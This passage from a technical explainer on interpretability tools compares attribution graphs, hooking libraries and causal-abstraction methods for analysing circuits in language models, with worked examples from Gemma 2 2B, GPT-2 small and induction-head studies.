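The contributions are exact only for this *replacement model*, which has substitute MLPs and fixed attention. Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 at "Dallas", and a head with an attention weight of 0.75 carries it to the last token. If we ignore the head's own matrices, the graph shows a contribution of 3. It doesn't show why the weight was 0.75, so if another feature caused the head to attend to "Dallas", that influence is missing.

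An attribution graph treats attention as given. This would be a serious omission for the indirect-object task, because the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that these circuits often miss features relevant to attention, and they cite later work that tries to add them.

A researcher can test a graph by changing its features and rerunning the model. For "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the graph for Gemma 2 2B had features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". Hanna and colleagues multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set features for California to ten times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44.1% to 8.7%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30.3%. This is good evidence that the features can control the answer, but weaker evidence about how much the model normally relies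 on them, because the changes were far larger than ordinary variation.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, which announced the library, also describes the graphs as only a partial account of the model's steps. Each graph covers a single prompt, and Hanna and colleagues don't yet know how to combine many graphs into one account of a task.

### The tools compared

The table gives the claims each approach can check, with the main reason or limit.

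| Approach | Presence | Effect | Path | Completeness | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module hooks | At module inputs and outputs | If the change reaches every consumer | Only into consumers that are modules | No, functional calls are missing | Only if the server runs hooks |
| Hook points in HookedTransformer | At named sites | Yes | Yes, with separate query, key and value inputs | For heads and MLPs | No, it is a rewritten copy |
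| Symbolic tracing | Any recorded operation | Yes | Yes, by changing one node's input | If no leaf hides operations | No, it runs a traced version |
| TorchLens | Any recorded function call | Yes | The record shows paths, but changing an output affects every consumer | For one run, down to built-in functions | Only in eager execution |
| Compiled-graph capture | Any captured operation | Yes | Yes, by changing one node's input | If there are no graph breaks or opaque modules | Closer, but the server may compile differently |
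| NNsight with `source` | Modules and calls inside them | Yes | Into one module or call at a time | No, bare operators probably lack sites | Partly, through its vLLM version |
| circuit-tracer | Features the transcoders learned | Yes, by changing features | Yes, with attention held fixed | No, because of error nodes and attention | No, it analyses a replacement model |
| vLLM-Lens | Residual stream | Yes, by steering | No | No | Yes, for models served with vLLM |

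No approach covers every column, and those that expose the most sites tend to be furthest from the deployed model. By default, circuit-tracer is two steps away from that model, because it adds transcoders to a HookedTransformer, which is a copy of the model. Its NNsight backend works with Hugging Face's models directly but is slower and still experimental.

Researchers can narrow the gap without repeating a whole study. They can search for a circuit in a tool with many sites, then choose one prediction that involves only the residual stream and test it in the serving engine. For example, if adding a vector after layer 12 changes the answer in HookedTransformer, adding the equivalent vector in vLLM should change it too. If it does, the test confirms only one consequence of the circuit. For closed models, only the company that runs them can do this test.

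### Full graphs or coarse sites

Researchers can represent a model as a graph of every operation or of only a few sites per layer. The best argument for the fuller graph comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' work on induction heads. In the standard explanation, an induction head's keys come from a previous-token head in an earlier layer, while its queries and values depend directly on the tokens. In a two-layer model without MLPs, the paths in this explanation accounted for only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the model's predictions, where 0% is the result of feeding the induction heads an unrelated text. Adding further paths raised the figure to 73.5%. Patching whole heads would have identified the right heads but not shown how much the standard explanation left out.

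There are also strong reasons to use coarse sites. Most hypotheses in this field are about heads, MLPs and the residual stream, and they are harder to test against a list of thousands of operations. On prompts like "The organization estimates that 50-", paths through 8 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads recovered 98.0% of the model's performance. Causal abstraction also lets researchers merge several activations into one variable, so a coarse description can be exactly right.

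The induction study used whole heads as nodes and needed separate connections between them, not smaller parts. Coarse nodes are therefore enough for most path claims if every value passes through some node and the tool can change each connection separately. The module tree in the running example fails this condition because it leaves out the sum. A graph can include an opaque module as a node, but it can't support claims about what happens inside that module.

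A full operation graph is most useful as an inventory for checking completeness claims. A researcher can compare it with the coarse list to find computations the list leaves out, then run the experiments on the coarse list. The graph is also necessary when a claim concerns something inside one of the coarse list's nodes, such as an attention pattern.

### Units that a graph doesn't identify

Geiger and colleagues observe that, in one sense, researchers already know every low-level causal fact about a neural network, since they have all its weights and operations. A complete graph presents those facts in order but doesn't show which numbers belong together or what they stand for.

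Suppose a network stores two facts, p and q, in two neurons as a = p + q and b = p − q. In one run p is 1 and q is 0, so the neurons hold (1, 1). In another, p is 0 and q is 1, so they hold (1, −1). A researcher wants to copy only p from the second run into the first. Copying neuron a changes nothing, because it holds 1 in both runs. Copying neuron b gives (1, −1), which changes both facts. Changing only p requires setting the neurons to (0, 0), values they held in neither run.

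The researcher could find it by converting the neurons to p = (a + b)/2 and q = (a − b)/2, replacing p, and converting back. But the graph contains only a and b, so it doesn't show which of countless possible conversions to use. Distributed alignment search looks for a useful conversion by training on interventions. Transcoders learn theirs from activations alone, and someone then has to work out what each feature means.

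Geiger and colleagues argue that any choice of units is a hypothesis that experiments can refute. A tool can help test such a hypothesis by letting researchers read a whole vector, change it along any direction, and pass the result to every component that uses it. The researchers still have to propose the direction.
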